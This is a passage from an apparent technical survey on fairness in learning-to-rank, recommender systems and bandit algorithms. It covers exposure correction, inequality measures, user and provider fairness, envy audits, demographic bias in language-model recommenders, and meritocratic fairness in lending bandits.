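*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news site with ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles. Of its readers, 51% want only the right-leaning articles and 49% only the left-leaning ones. A single list for everyone, sorted by average relevance, puts all the left-leaning articles last. As with the women among the six job applicants, a small difference in relevance then leads to a large difference in exposure. With logarithmic weights, the left-leaning articles get 45% less exposure for 4% less relevance. Showing each reader their preferred side first shrinks the exposure gap to about 1%, and nobody gets a worse list than before.

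Personalized lists can also be unfair to items where a single shared list would not be. Suppose a service recommends one song to each listener. Half the listeners love song A (relevance 0.9) and dislike song B (0.1), the other half feel the opposite, and everyone likes song C (0.8). C has the highest average relevance, 0.8 against 0.5 for the others, but a service that picks each listener's best match never recommends it. Exposure in proportion to average relevance would give C 44% of the recommendations and lower the average relevance of what listeners receive from 0.90 to 0.86.

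### How an early click becomes merit

In practice the service has to learn these relevances from clicks, and the clicks depend on what it showed. Suppose two new songs, D and E, each appeal to 40% of listeners. Every listener looks at the first song in the list, and half look at the second. The service puts the song with more clicks first and breaks ties at random.

While the order is random, each song gets a click from 30% of listeners. Then D happens to get an early click and moves to the top. From then on, 40% of listeners click on D and 20% on E. After 1,000 listeners, D has about 400 clicks and E about 200, so D looks twice as good. Collecting more data this way only strengthens the false conclusion. E has a reasonable chance of catching up while it is one click behind, but once it is five clicks behind, its chance of ever catching up is below 1%.

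A check for proportional exposure would miss the problem if it used these clicks to measure merit. D has twice the exposure and twice the clicks, so the ratio of exposure to measured merit is the same for both songs.

This is popularity bias, in which items with a head start get more exposure than their relevance justifies. The example does not depend on who made the songs. Discrimination against a protected group occurs when a trait such as sex, or a proxy for it, lowers the exposure of the group's members. The two are easy to confuse in practice. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) cites a study of 330,000 users of one music service, in which female artists made up 25% of what people listened to. That figure could reflect the recommendations, the listeners' tastes or the number of women among the artists. Whatever the cause, a feedback loop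 can amplify the imbalance, because artists who start with fewer clicks get fewer chances to gain more.

The remedies also differ. Ending the feedback loop won't help women enough if listeners skip their songs out of prejudice. Equal exposure for women and men could still leave one star of each sex with nearly all the exposure their group receives.

### Paying back a shortfall

FairCo, proposed by Morik and colleagues, first corrects the merit estimates and then the exposure. It estimates relevance by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at the item's position. Only half the listeners looked at the second position, so E's 200 clicks count double, and both songs have an estimated relevance of 40%.

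FairCo then keeps an account for each group of items, which can be a protected group, one provider's catalogue or a single item. It divides the group's average exposure so far by its average relevance and compares this ratio with the highest ratio of any group:

shortfall of a group = users so far × (highest ratio − the group's ratio).

For each new user, it sorts the items by

estimated relevance to this user + λ × shortfall of the item's group.

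After 1,000 listeners, D's ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 and E's is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so E's shortfall is 1,250. With λ = 0.01, which worked well in all the paper's experiments, E gets a bonus of 12.5. Relevance never exceeds 1, so E comes first for everybody. Each listener then reduces the shortfall by 1.25, so it is gone after another 1,000. From then on, the bonus stays small enough for individual tastes to matter. A listener who prefers D by 0.1 still sees D first as long as E's shortfall is below 10, and listeners without a preference later see E first, which reduces the shortfall again.

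Morik and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks at least as fast as 1/τ, where τ is the number of users. Once a group's bonus exceeds 1, its items outrank everything from the group that is ahead, so the shortfall stops growing and becomes negligible when spread over more and more users. The proof treats the merit estimates as fixed and assumes that putting a group on top is enough to close its gap, an assumption that fails when the groups' merits are very far apart.

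The experiments used simulated readers and 30 news articles at a time from left-leaning and right-leaning sources. Relevance estimates from raw clicks stayed off by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how many readers came, while the corrected estimates approached the true values. But better estimates alone barely reduced unfairness, as the 51% example would suggest. Adding the bonus reduced it substantially, with little loss of ranking quality. The bonus also worked when the first readers all leaned right, which hurt sorting by raw clicks the most. A linear program similar to Singh and Joachims's did no better and needed far more computation.

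The results were similar for personal lists of 100 films from five Hollywood studios, based on the ratings of 10,000 users. These were the films that divided users most, and each studio had films that some users loved, so fairness probably reduced the quality of the lists only slightly. A version of FairCo designed to make clicks proportional could make exposure less fair.

In the simulations, users looked at each place with exactly the probability that FairCo assumed, which gave the method an important advantage. If only a quarter of listeners looked at the second place and the service assumed that half did, it would estimate E's relevance at 20% instead of 40%.

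FairCo's correction also can't help an item that nobody has had a chance to see, because there are no clicks to correct. The system has to explore by showing such items anyway. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, found in simulations that structured exploration made outcomes fairer for content creators and kept users satisfied. In tests on film data, exploration helped when the platform introduced it early, but it helped less when the existing bias was stronger.

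### Five providers, two recommenders

Suppose a platform with five providers tests two recommenders, each of which distributes 100 units of exposure. Recommender P gives the first provider much less than the others (4 units, against 24 each), and recommender Q gives the fifth much more (40 units, against 15 each).

The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, sorts the exposures from smallest to largest and computes

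G = Σ (2j − n − 1) × x(j) / (n × Σ x(j)),

where x(j) is the j-th smallest of n exposures. Equal exposure gives 0. For P, the sum on top is −4×4 − 2×24 + 0×24 + 2×24 + 4×24 = 80, so G = 80/500 = 0.16. For Q it is 0.20.

The generalized entropy index divides each exposure by the mean to get s(j), and has a parameter α that determines which inequalities matter most:

GEI(α) = Σ (s(j)^α − 1) / (n × α × (α − 1)).

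This formula doesn't work for α = 0 or α = 1. The index is instead the average of −ln s(j) when α = 0, and the average of s(j) × ln s(j) when α = 1. A low α gives more weight to providers with very little exposure, and a high α gives more weight to those with a great deal.

| Measure | P | Q | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.160 | 0.200 | P |
| GEI(0) | 0.176 | 0.092 | Q |
| GEI(1) | 0.111 | 0.105 | Q |
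| GEI(2) | 0.080 | 0.125 | P |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Which recommender is more equal depends on the measure.

The generalized entropy index can also help separate popularity bias from differences between groups, because it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Suppose that under Q two women get 15 units each and three men get 15, 15 and 40. The men average 23.3 units and the women 15, but for α = 2 the gap between the sexes accounts for only 0.021 of the total 0.125. The rest comes from one man's lead over the other two. If the man with 40 units were a woman instead, women would have the higher average, but the total and the Gini index would stay the same.

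### Faults in common measures

Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), examines how fairness measures behave when they compare individual items. Many of these measures cannot reach the ends of their scale. Suppose ten users get ten recommendations each from a catalogue of 1,000 items. Even if no item appears twice, 900 items are never recommended, and the Gini index is 0.90. If all ten users get the same ten items, it is 0.99. A reader who expects scores to range from 0 to 1 would therefore judge the fairest possible system to be very unfair. Rampisela rescales the index so that the best achievable result is 0 and the worst is 1.

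Several other measures have faults of their own:

| Measure | What it calculates | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly recommendations are spread over items | Requires the logarithm of zero if any item gets no recommendation |
| Qualification fairness | Share of items with at least one recommendation | Ignores how many each item gets |
| Satisfied items | Share of items with at least (places ÷ items) recommendations, rounded down | Always perfect if there are fewer places than items |
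| Jain's index | (Σ x)² / (n × Σ x²), for the numbers of recommendations x | Stays near 0 if a single item is very popular |
| User-item disparity | Squared gaps between each user's list and random exposure | Same for every recommender if each user gets one list |

Leaving out items without recommendations easily fixes the fault in entropy, but the formula as written failed for all seven recommenders on all six of Rampisela's datasets. Jain's index is harder to interpret. If 1,000 users each get one song that everybody gets and nine that nobody else gets, 90% of a catalogue of 10,000 songs reaches somebody, yet Jain's index is only 0.01.

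On music data from Last.fm, one recommender scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.68 on qualification fairness and 0.76 on the repaired entropy, even though 1 means perfectly fair on all three. The measures mostly ranked the recommenders in the same order of fairness, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for judging a single one. Several measures that combine exposure with relevance stayed close to their fairest value whatever the system recommended, and Rampisela advises measuring fairness and relevance separately.

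The same experiments suggest that recommenders can sometimes be fairer to items with little loss of ranking quality. The two most accurate recommenders on the Last.fm data had nearly the same ranking quality, 0.223 and 0.219, but the first showed only 43% of the items to any user, while the second showed 68%.

### When the order of methods reverses

Agreement on the order is less reliable when the comparison includes methods designed for fairness. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, compared eight such methods on data from Amazon, the games platform Steam and a beer review site. They tuned each method to keep about 90% of the accuracy of the recommender it modified. These are the results for two methods, FairRec and ElasticRank, on one recommender for beer, where the providers are breweries:

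| Method | GEI(0) | GEI(0.5) | GEI(1) | GEI(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairRec | 0.893 | 0.822 | 0.933 | 1.952 |
| ElasticRank | 1.222 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 1.561 |

FairRec was the best of the eight methods if neglected breweries matter most, and ElasticRank was the best if the main worry is that a few breweries dominate. FairRec scored better than ElasticRank on the Gini index. Of twelve reversals in the order of methods that Li and colleagues checked on Steam, seven occurred in all five runs and four more in four of the five. In some settings, however, the same method was best for every α.

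The figures for α = 0 need particular care, because a provider without exposure makes the index infinite. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹² of the mean exposure to every provider's exposure. With the 42 providers in the Steam data, each one without exposure then adds about 0.66 to the index. In a test run, the method SDRO left out eight providers, which contributed about 5.3 of its score of 6.8. Its score therefore depended mostly on how many providers it left out and on the arbitrary amount added. Another method, PMMF, left out two providers and scored 1.96, worse than the 1.77 of FOCF, which left out none. When the researchers added 10⁻⁹ of the mean instead, PMMF scored 1.63, better than FOCF. The reversal on the beer data doesn't have this weakness, since FairRec also leads for α = 0.5, where the added amount hardly matters.

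### What a provider is owed

Researchers disagree on whether to compare items or providers. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) adds up the exposure of all of a provider's items, while Li and colleagues take the average per item. Suppose a record label has 100 songs, a musician has one, and every song gets ten views. The averages are equal, but the label's total is 100 times the musician's. Equal totals would give the musician's only song as much exposure as the label's whole catalogue. Providers could exploit either rule. The label gains by registering as several providers if totals must be equal, and by adding songs if averages must be equal.

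The choice of unit can also hide the providers most at risk. Li and colleagues merged all breweries with fewer than ten beers in the data into a single provider. This removed nearly half the breweries from the comparison, and they concede it may have changed which methods appeared fairest.

It is also unclear how far merit can justify inequality. The Gini and generalized entropy indices treat equal exposure as ideal unless one first divides each provider's exposure by a target. Suppose the star under recommender Q has an average relevance of 0.8 and the other four providers 0.3. Exposures of 40 for the star and 15 for each of the others are proportional to relevance, so every measure of inequality in the ratios of exposure to relevance is zero. But if the relevances come from raw clicks, the star's 0.8 may be the result of an early lead.

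Nearly all of this evidence comes from recorded data or simulated users. Rampisela notes that few studies have tested fairness on live systems and that offline and online results can conflict. Exposure calculated from lists may not match the attention items receive, and providers may react to their exposure by leaving or changing what they offer.

Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues question whether fair exposure helps the people it is for in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026). In data from a large dating platform, people with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and the risk of leaving fell most with the first few matches. Exposure in proportion to merit gives the most to popular people, who may need it least, so Kishimoto and colleagues argue that it would keep people on the platform only by luck. Their data don't prove that matches make people stay, since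 those who rarely log in probably get fewer matches and leave anyway. But if they are right, a platform could meet its exposure target and still lose many of the people the target was meant to protect.

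## Fairness to users and to both sides of a platform

A recommender can share exposure fairly among providers and still serve some users badly. Average accuracy can miss this, because a music service with mostly young listeners can score well overall even if it serves older listeners poorly.

### Who gets good recommendations

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared the accuracy of recommenders for users of different ages and sexes. They measured how well the recommenders predicted a held-back part of each user's history, using film ratings from MovieLens (about a million ratings from 6,040 people, 28% of them women) and listening records from Last.fm. Accuracy differed between groups in both datasets, but it was not always lower for smaller groups, so collecting more data from a small group may not close its gap.

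A replication, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men and that accuracy declined steadily with age. This seems to be partly because the groups differed in how much they used a service and how popular their tastes were, both of which predicted accuracy well.

In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) expected children to get poor recommendations because adults produce most of the data. They trained recommenders on three months of Last.fm records from 18,065 people and tested on a later month. The table gives ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The values are tiny because each recommender picked 50 songs from 159,900, so only the comparisons matter.

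| Recommender | Ages 12–16 | Ages 17–29 | Ages 30–65 | Ages 12–16, trained only on children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iALS | 0.0269 | 0.0185 | 0.0174 | 0.0270 |
| RP3β | 0.0146 | 0.0129 | 0.0104 | 0.0026 |
| Most popular songs | 0.0061 | 0.0055 | 0.0052 | 0.0112 |

Children got the best recommendations and people over 30 the worst, although the differences on this measure were not significant for RP3β and the list of popular songs. Ungruh and colleagues suggest that children are easier to predict because they prefer songs that are popular with everybody. Training on the 1,215 children alone made no difference to iALS but made RP3β much worse, apparently because it needs the adults' data to find connections between songs. A separate system for an underserved group can therefore give that group worse recommendations.

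These studies don't establish a general pattern. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 50 papers from a conference's reproducibility track and found that they mostly relied on the same few datasets as the research they were checking.

Similar averages for groups can also hide large differences between people. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) divided film viewers into 12 groups by sex, age and occupation. For their most accurate recommender, the Gini index of accuracy was 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. Some of the inequality between individuals must be noise, since a list of ten films can easily miss the few that a person happened to watch next, but chance is unlikely to explain all of a difference that large.

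### Equality by serving everyone worse

*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) describes a recommender as fairer if it works equally well for everyone than if it works very well for some and fails others. But as with the bank's error rates, a site can also achieve equality by serving the better-off group worse. If men get six good recommendations out of ten and women get four, the site can make them equal by replacing two of the men's good recommendations with bad ones.

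If no user gets anything relevant, the spread of accuracy across users is zero, so a recommender can score as fair by this measure while serving everyone badly. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recommenders on four datasets. On the video data, the least accurate recommender had a ranking quality of 0.009, against 0.038 for the best, but it also had the smallest spread and so was the fairest by that measure. The least accurate recommender also had the smallest spread on one of the two sets of film ratings.

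The worst-group criterion avoids this, but it still compares people whose tastes may not be equally predictable. A listener who plays only chart hits will nearly always get better recommendations than one who collects rare field recordings, and this may be no one's fault.

### Envy between users

Envy-freeness avoids comparing one user's satisfaction with another's. Write U(a, b) for the value to user a of the recommendations that user b receives. User a does not envy b if

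U(a, a) ≥ U(a, b) − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose a job site shows Ana a list of nursing jobs and Ben a list of engineering jobs, and these are the chances that each finds something suitable:

| | Nursing list | Engineering list |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Neither Ana nor Ben would swap lists, so there is no envy. A parity rule that required the same mix of jobs for both would give Ana 0.45 and Ben 0.40. A rule requiring equal accuracy would allow different lists, but Ana would have to drop to 0.6 unless the site could find Ben better jobs.

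Now suppose Ana is an engineer and the site shows her nursing jobs because she is a woman. Ben's list would suit her better than her own, so she envies him, and the criterion detects the problem without the site having to know anyone's sex. It would miss the problem if no user received the good engineering jobs, because Ana can only envy a list that another user receives.

Recorded data are a poor way to check whether users would be better off with someone else's recommendations. On one set of film ratings, Rampisela and colleagues found that 59% to 71% of users, depending on the recommender, would have done noticeably better with another user's list. But each user's list was compared with 2,177 others, and some of those would match anyone's later viewing by chance.

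*Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2022) proposes a live audit instead. The auditor sometimes gives a user recommendations from the policy the site applies to another user, and compares how the user reacts to these and to their own recommendations. This is a bandit problem in which the arms are other users' recommendations. The auditor doesn't need to try everyone's. If Ben envied more than a tenth of the other users, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the users he envied, however many users the site has.

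The audit can leave users less satisfied, because it shows them recommendations meant for somebody else. Do and colleagues therefore limit how far a user's total satisfaction may fall below its normal level. Suppose the limit is 5% and other people's lists are all as useless to Ben as Ana's. Each trial lowers his satisfaction by 0.4 and the limit allows a loss of 0.03 per visit, so the auditor can run a trial in about one visit out of 13. If it takes 20 trials to rule out each of 29 lists, the audit needs nearly 8,000 visits. A music service that plays Ben dozens of songs a day might be able to complete the audit, but a job site could not.

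### Comparing similar users

Individual fairness offers a cheaper check, because it uses recorded data and compares only people who resemble each other. The measure that Rampisela and colleagues introduced in 2026, called PUF, is the average over all pairs of users of

similarity of the two users × difference in their accuracy.

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the overlap in what two users have watched or played. Suppose Ana and Ben have a similarity of 0.9, and Cleo has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. If their accuracies are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, PUF is (0.36 + 0.04 + 0) / 3 = 0.13. If Ben's accuracy is 0.8 instead, PUF falls to 0.03, because the users who differ in accuracy now have little in common. The standard deviation of the accuracies is the same in both cases.

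PUF took less than 40 seconds per recommender, while the envy measures took up to 34 minutes. It shares the weakness of giving good scores to recommenders that serve everyone badly, and on the video data the least accurate recommender also scored as the fairest. A second weakness seems more serious. If women and men on a site have watched entirely different films, their similarity is zero, so the site could serve every man perfectly and every woman terribly and still have a PUF of zero. PUF is best at finding unexplained differences among people with the same tastes, and it can't replace a comparison of groups.

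### A minimum for providers and little envy for users

FairRec, which Patro, Biswas and colleagues published in 2020, protects both sides of the platform, whereas each criterion so far protects only one. With m users, n items and k places in each user's list, it aims to put every item in at least mk/n lists, rounded down, which is the most that a site can guarantee to all items at once. It also guarantees that if one user envies another's list, removing a single item from that list would end the envy.

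Take three users, four songs and lists of two. There are six places, so each song should appear at least once. These are the songs' relevances:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first phase, FairRec makes as many copies of each song as the minimum requires, which is one here, and the users take turns picking their favourite among those left. Ana takes P, Ben takes Q, Cleo takes R, and Ana has to take S. In the second phase, copies are unlimited, and the users continue in the same order until their lists are full. Ben and Cleo both add P.

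Ana now has P and S, worth 1.1 to her, and she would prefer Ben's P and Q, worth 1.7. Without P, his list would be worth only 0.8 to her, so FairRec's guarantee holds. The guarantee is weak for a list of two songs, since it ignores half of what Ben has, but it is much stronger for a list of 20, where it ignores only one song in 20.

The minimum for items has exceptions too. The first phase ends early if the next user's list already contains every song that still has copies. Those songs all fit on one list, so at most k can miss their minimum. The guarantee doesn't depend on merit, so a song that nobody likes gets the same guarantee as any other. This helps explain why FairRec did so well for neglected breweries in the comparison of provider fairness by Li and colleagues.

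### Lorenz curves

FairRec can keep its guarantees and still produce a wasteful allocation. Ana could have kept P and Q while Ben got P and R and Cleo got P and S. Every song would appear as often as before, but the users' total would rise from 4.0 to 4.2, and the worst-off user would have 1.2 instead of 1.1.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided Fairness in Rankings via Lorenz Dominance*, use a tool from welfare economics to find such improvements. A generalised Lorenz curve plots the running total of people's benefits, from worst-off to best-off. Its first point is the worst-off person's benefit, its second is the combined benefit of the two worst-off, and so on. One set of lists dominates another if neither its user curve nor its item curve is lower at any point, and at least one of them is higher somewhere. A set that no other dominates is Lorenz efficient.

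| Lists for Ana, Ben and Cleo | Users' curve | Items' curve |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites: PQ, PQ, PQ | 1.4, 3.0, 4.7 | 0, 0, 3, 6 |
| FairRec: PS, PQ, PR | 1.1, 2.4, 4.0 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Improved: PQ, PR, PS | 1.2, 2.5, 4.2 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Highest welfare: PQ, PQ, RS | 0.9, 2.5, 4.2 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |

The improved lists dominate FairRec's. None of the other pairs can be ordered this way, because what one side gains the other loses. To choose among them, Do and colleagues maximise a welfare function

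W = (1 − λ) × Σ f(benefit of each user) + λ × Σ g(exposure of each item),

where λ sets the weight of the items. The functions f and g rise more and more slowly, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. With square roots, a song's first appearance adds 1 and its third only 0.32. Any set of lists that maximises such a function is Lorenz efficient. It also never pays to spoil one user's list merely to make users equal, since that lowers W. The computation is manageable because each step only needs to sort the items for each user.

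With square roots and equal weights, the last row of the table scores highest. This is odd for a method meant to favour the worst-off, because Cleo already has the least when everyone gets their favourites, and she now loses more than a third of it. She is given R and S because she dislikes them least. If users count four times as much as items, Cleo gets P and R, and nobody is shown S. The function gives extra weight to people who are badly off, but large enough gains to others still outweigh their losses. A platform that finds this unacceptable needs a function that rises even more slowly for users, or a guaranteed minimum.

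### When every user is also an item

On a dating site, everyone receives recommendations and also appears in other people's. Job sites are similar, since employers and candidates choose each other. Do and colleagues add up each person's benefits from the two roles, so someone who gets a poor list can be compensated by appearing more often in others' lists. But a recommendation is of little use unless both people are interested, so showing an unpopular person to a hundred others who would all decline doesn't help anybody.

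Kishimoto and colleagues doubt that fair exposure keeps people on a platform, so they designed an algorithm, MRet, that aims directly at keeping them. It estimates how each person's chance of staying rises with their number of matches, then recommends the candidates who most increase the combined chances of both sides. Suppose a match would raise a visitor's chance of staying by 10 percentage points. A popular candidate would match with him half the time and gain 1 point, while one with few matches would match with him 30% of the time and gain 30 points. The expected combined gains are roughly 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 points and 0.3 × 40 = 12 points, so MRet recommends the second candidate. An algorithm that maximises matches would pick the first, and exposure in proportion to merit would also favour her if she is as popular with other visitors.

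In simulations with 1,000 users on each side, MRet kept more users on the platform than any competitor, though it produced only about 70% as many matches as the algorithm that maximised matches. That algorithm kept hardly more users than random recommendations did. FairCo, Morik and colleagues' method, which compensates for shortfalls in exposure, spread matches about as evenly as MRet but didn't account for how many each user needed to be content.

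A second simulation used data from a large Japanese dating platform, where most pairs have no chance of matching. FairCo, which is designed to make exposure fair, kept far fewer people on the platform than simply maximising matches did, and MRet again kept the most.

I would not read this as a general verdict on fair exposure.

Kishimoto and colleagues gave FairCo's correction a weight of 100, ten thousand times the value that worked well for Morik and colleagues, so compatibility has almost no effect on the ranking. They report that other weights led to the same conclusion, but that test used the artificial data. The simulation also assumes that matches make people stay, which the platform's data don't prove.

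Retention is also a questionable substitute for fairness. MRet penalises loyalty by giving fewer matches to people who would stay anyway. It also counts someone who finds a partner and leaves as a loss, although most people join a dating site to find one.

### Language models that know who the user is

Users can describe themselves in plain words to a recommender based on a language model, so a tester can change only the stated trait in a request and compare the resulting lists. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, with requests for songs and films from fans of a named artist or director. They compared each list with the one for a fan who stated no trait, and found that some groups' lists were consistently closer to that list than others' were.

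If two lists of ten songs share eight, their overlap is 8 out of 12 different songs, or 67%. That figure means little on its own because a model may give different answers to the same request, so the tester has to repeat identical requests first and then look for differences larger than that variation. Changing the stated trait can also miss discrimination based on indirect signs. *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models ranked items differently for users with different names, even when the users stated no trait.

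Recommendations can depend on a user's demographics and still be fair. A viewer who says they are 12 should get different films from one who says they are 50, and a listener's country may be a good clue to which languages they understand. Using demographics is harder to defend if the user's history already shows what they like, or if it makes their recommendations worse.

In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues measured accuracy with and without three stated traits, in addition to the user's history. They didn't swap one trait for another, so their results can't show which trait mattered. For most of the four models, the traits made little difference:

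| Model and data | Accuracy without traits | Accuracy with traits | Gini between groups without | Gini between groups with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, films | 0.231 | 0.215 | 0.130 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.207 | 0.221 | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Ministral-8B, music | 0.310 | 0.208 | 0.285 | 0.358 |

Personalisation is a plausible defence for Qwen's film lists, which became more accurate and more equal between groups, but it fails for Ministral's music lists, whose accuracy fell by a third. All four models are small and date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models.

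Accuracy alone can't justify a changed list where the stakes are high. If women have clicked on fewer engineering jobs because sites rarely showed them any, a model that shows women fewer such jobs will look accurate on past clicks. The envy test is more informative here. The site can show Ana the list it would have given her if she had said she was a man, and see whether she prefers it to her own.

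## Bandit learning when the options are people

A lender that sees repayments only on the loans it made faces a bandit problem, and it has to treat applicants fairly while it still has little evidence about them.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into k groups and makes one loan a day. Each group is an arm with a repayment rate that the lender doesn't know, and the lender learns nothing about the other groups from a loan to one. If one group repays seven of its first ten loans and another repays six of ten, the second could easily have the higher repayment rate. A lender that now lends only to the first group will never find out, so it has to explore by sometimes lending to the group with the worse record.

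Exploration costs money if that group really is worse. Regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = T × (best group's repayment rate) − expected repayments on the T loans made.

If the two groups repay at rates of 0.7 and 0.6, and 200 of the first 1,000 loans go to the second group, the regret is 200 × 0.1 = 20 repayments.

An algorithm can decide when it has explored enough by keeping a confidence interval for each arm, a range that contains the true rate with high probability. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of loans, so halving the width takes four times as many loans.

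### Never favouring the worse arm

Joseph and colleagues apply their rule, that nobody may be favoured over someone more qualified, to every round of learning. Write μ(i) for the true average reward of arm i and P(i) for the chance that the algorithm chooses it in a given round. The algorithm is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every two arms,

P(i) > P(j) only if μ(i) > μ(j).

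This is known as meritocratic fairness. A lender that knew all the rates could satisfy the rule without losing any return by always lending to the best group, so the rule reduces returns only because the lender has to learn the rates.

The standard optimistic algorithm violates this fairness condition. In each round, it chooses the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, which makes it explore groups it has rarely tried. Suppose the interval is 0.30 to 0.90 for a new group and 0.60 to 0.70 for a familiar one. The algorithm lends to the new group with probability 1, even if that group's true rate is 0.50 and the familiar group's is 0.65. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) points out that the share of such rounds falls towards zero, but the number of people who lose out to someone less qualified can still become large.

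Their remedy is to treat arms equally until the data show which is better. Two arms are linked if their intervals overlap, and a series of linked arms forms a chain. The algorithm finds the arm with the highest upper end and chooses at random among all the arms in its chain:

| Group | Interval | Chance of the loan, optimistic algorithm | Chance of the loan, chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 to 0.80 | 100% | 33% |
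| B | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0% | 33% |
| C | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0% | 33% |
| D | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

A and C don't overlap, so the lender can be confident that A is better, yet both get the same chance because each overlaps with B. B might be at least as good as A, so A's chance can't be higher than B's. C might be at least as good as B, so B's chance can't be higher than C's. C is worse than A, so C's chance can't be higher than A's. Only equal chances satisfy all three conditions. D is below the whole chain, and the algorithm never lends to it again.

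If the true rates are in the middle of the intervals, the lender can expect 56 repayments per 100 loans instead of the 70 it would get by lending only to A. More data would break the chain. If the estimates stay the same, about a quarter more data on B and C would separate C from the others, and about twice as much data on A and B would separate those two.

### A cost that grows with the cube

Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret of chaining is at most of order

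√(k³ × T × ln(Tk/δ)).

Without the fairness rule, good algorithms have a worst-case regret of order √(kT), so the rule multiplies the bound by roughly the number of arms. The extra factor arises because a chain of k arms can stretch over k intervals, so a random member may be much worse than the best one even when every interval is narrow.

No fair algorithm can avoid this. In the proof, the groups' repayment rates range from about one third to two thirds, in steps of 1/(3k). Each group's rate is equally likely to be either of two neighbouring steps, so any two neighbouring groups may have the same rate. Telling two steps apart takes about k² loans per group. Until then, a fair algorithm has to spread its loans over all k groups, which takes about k³ rounds. During that time it loses about one repayment for every six loans, because about half of randomly assigned loans are repaid, compared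 with about two thirds of loans to the best group. An algorithm without the fairness rule can start to do better after about k rounds. Doubling the number of groups therefore doubles the learning period for an ordinary algorithm and multiplies it by eight for a fair one.

### Judging the applicant as well as the group

In the contextual version, one applicant from each group arrives in each round, and the lender reads their applications before it chooses. Each group has its own unknown function that turns an application into an expected repayment rate. The rule now applies to individual applicants, so the lender must not favor a weaker applicant from a group with a high average over a stronger one from a group with a low average. Separate functions make sense when the same figures mean different things for different groups. For example, a test score may be weaker evidence of ability for students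 whose parents paid for tutoring.

How much fairness slows learning depends on the kind of function that links an applicant's features to repayment. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair algorithm can learn a given kind of function efficiently only if a second type of program can too. That program must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", and it may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Efficient learning is possible if repayment is a weighted sum of the applicant's features.

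A fair algorithm can take far longer than an ordinary one to learn some rules that look simple. Suppose people repay if they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous default. An ordinary algorithm can start with all possible conditions and, each time a borrower repays, cross off the ones that borrower didn't meet. Its regret grows only in proportion to the number of features d. But until it crosses off a condition that doesn't matter, it turns away good applicants who fail that condition and chooses equally good ones who meet it. A fair algorithm isn't allowed to do this, and in the worst case it needs on the order of 2ᵈ rounds, which is about a million for 20 features.

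The follow-up paper removes the groups and compares every pair of individuals. It also lets the lender make several loans per round by accepting whole chains from the top down and choosing at random within the last chain if not everyone fits. For weighted sums, it cuts the regret bound in the original setting from order T^(4/5) to order √T, with a factor of dk² for d features and k groups. This bound covers every possible grouping of the applicants, including groups the lender never recorded.

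### Three other ways to divide the loans

Meritocratic fairness allows an algorithm to always choose an arm that is only slightly better than the others. *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) objects to this and requires the chance of choosing an arm to equal the probability that its outcome would be the best, with ties broken at random. Suppose two groups repay 90% and 60% of their loans. If we compare one random borrower from each group, the first does better 36% of the time, the second does better 6% of the time, and they tie 58% of the time. The first group should therefore get 65% of the loans, which is the 36% plus half of the ties.

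The rule resembles Thompson sampling in rankings, which puts people at the top as often as the evidence suggests they belong there. But the randomness in Thompson sampling disappears as evidence accumulates. This rule's randomness comes from the uncertain outcome of a single loan, so the second group keeps its 35% even when the lender knows both rates exactly.

With other kinds of reward, the rule can contradict meritocratic fairness. If loans to one group always earn €100, and loans to another earn €110 in 60% of cases and nothing otherwise, loans to the second group earn €66 on average, but the rule gives that group 60% of the loans. For outcomes that are either success or failure, Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that first explores all options equally keeps the total shortfall from the selection chances the rule requires to order (kT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

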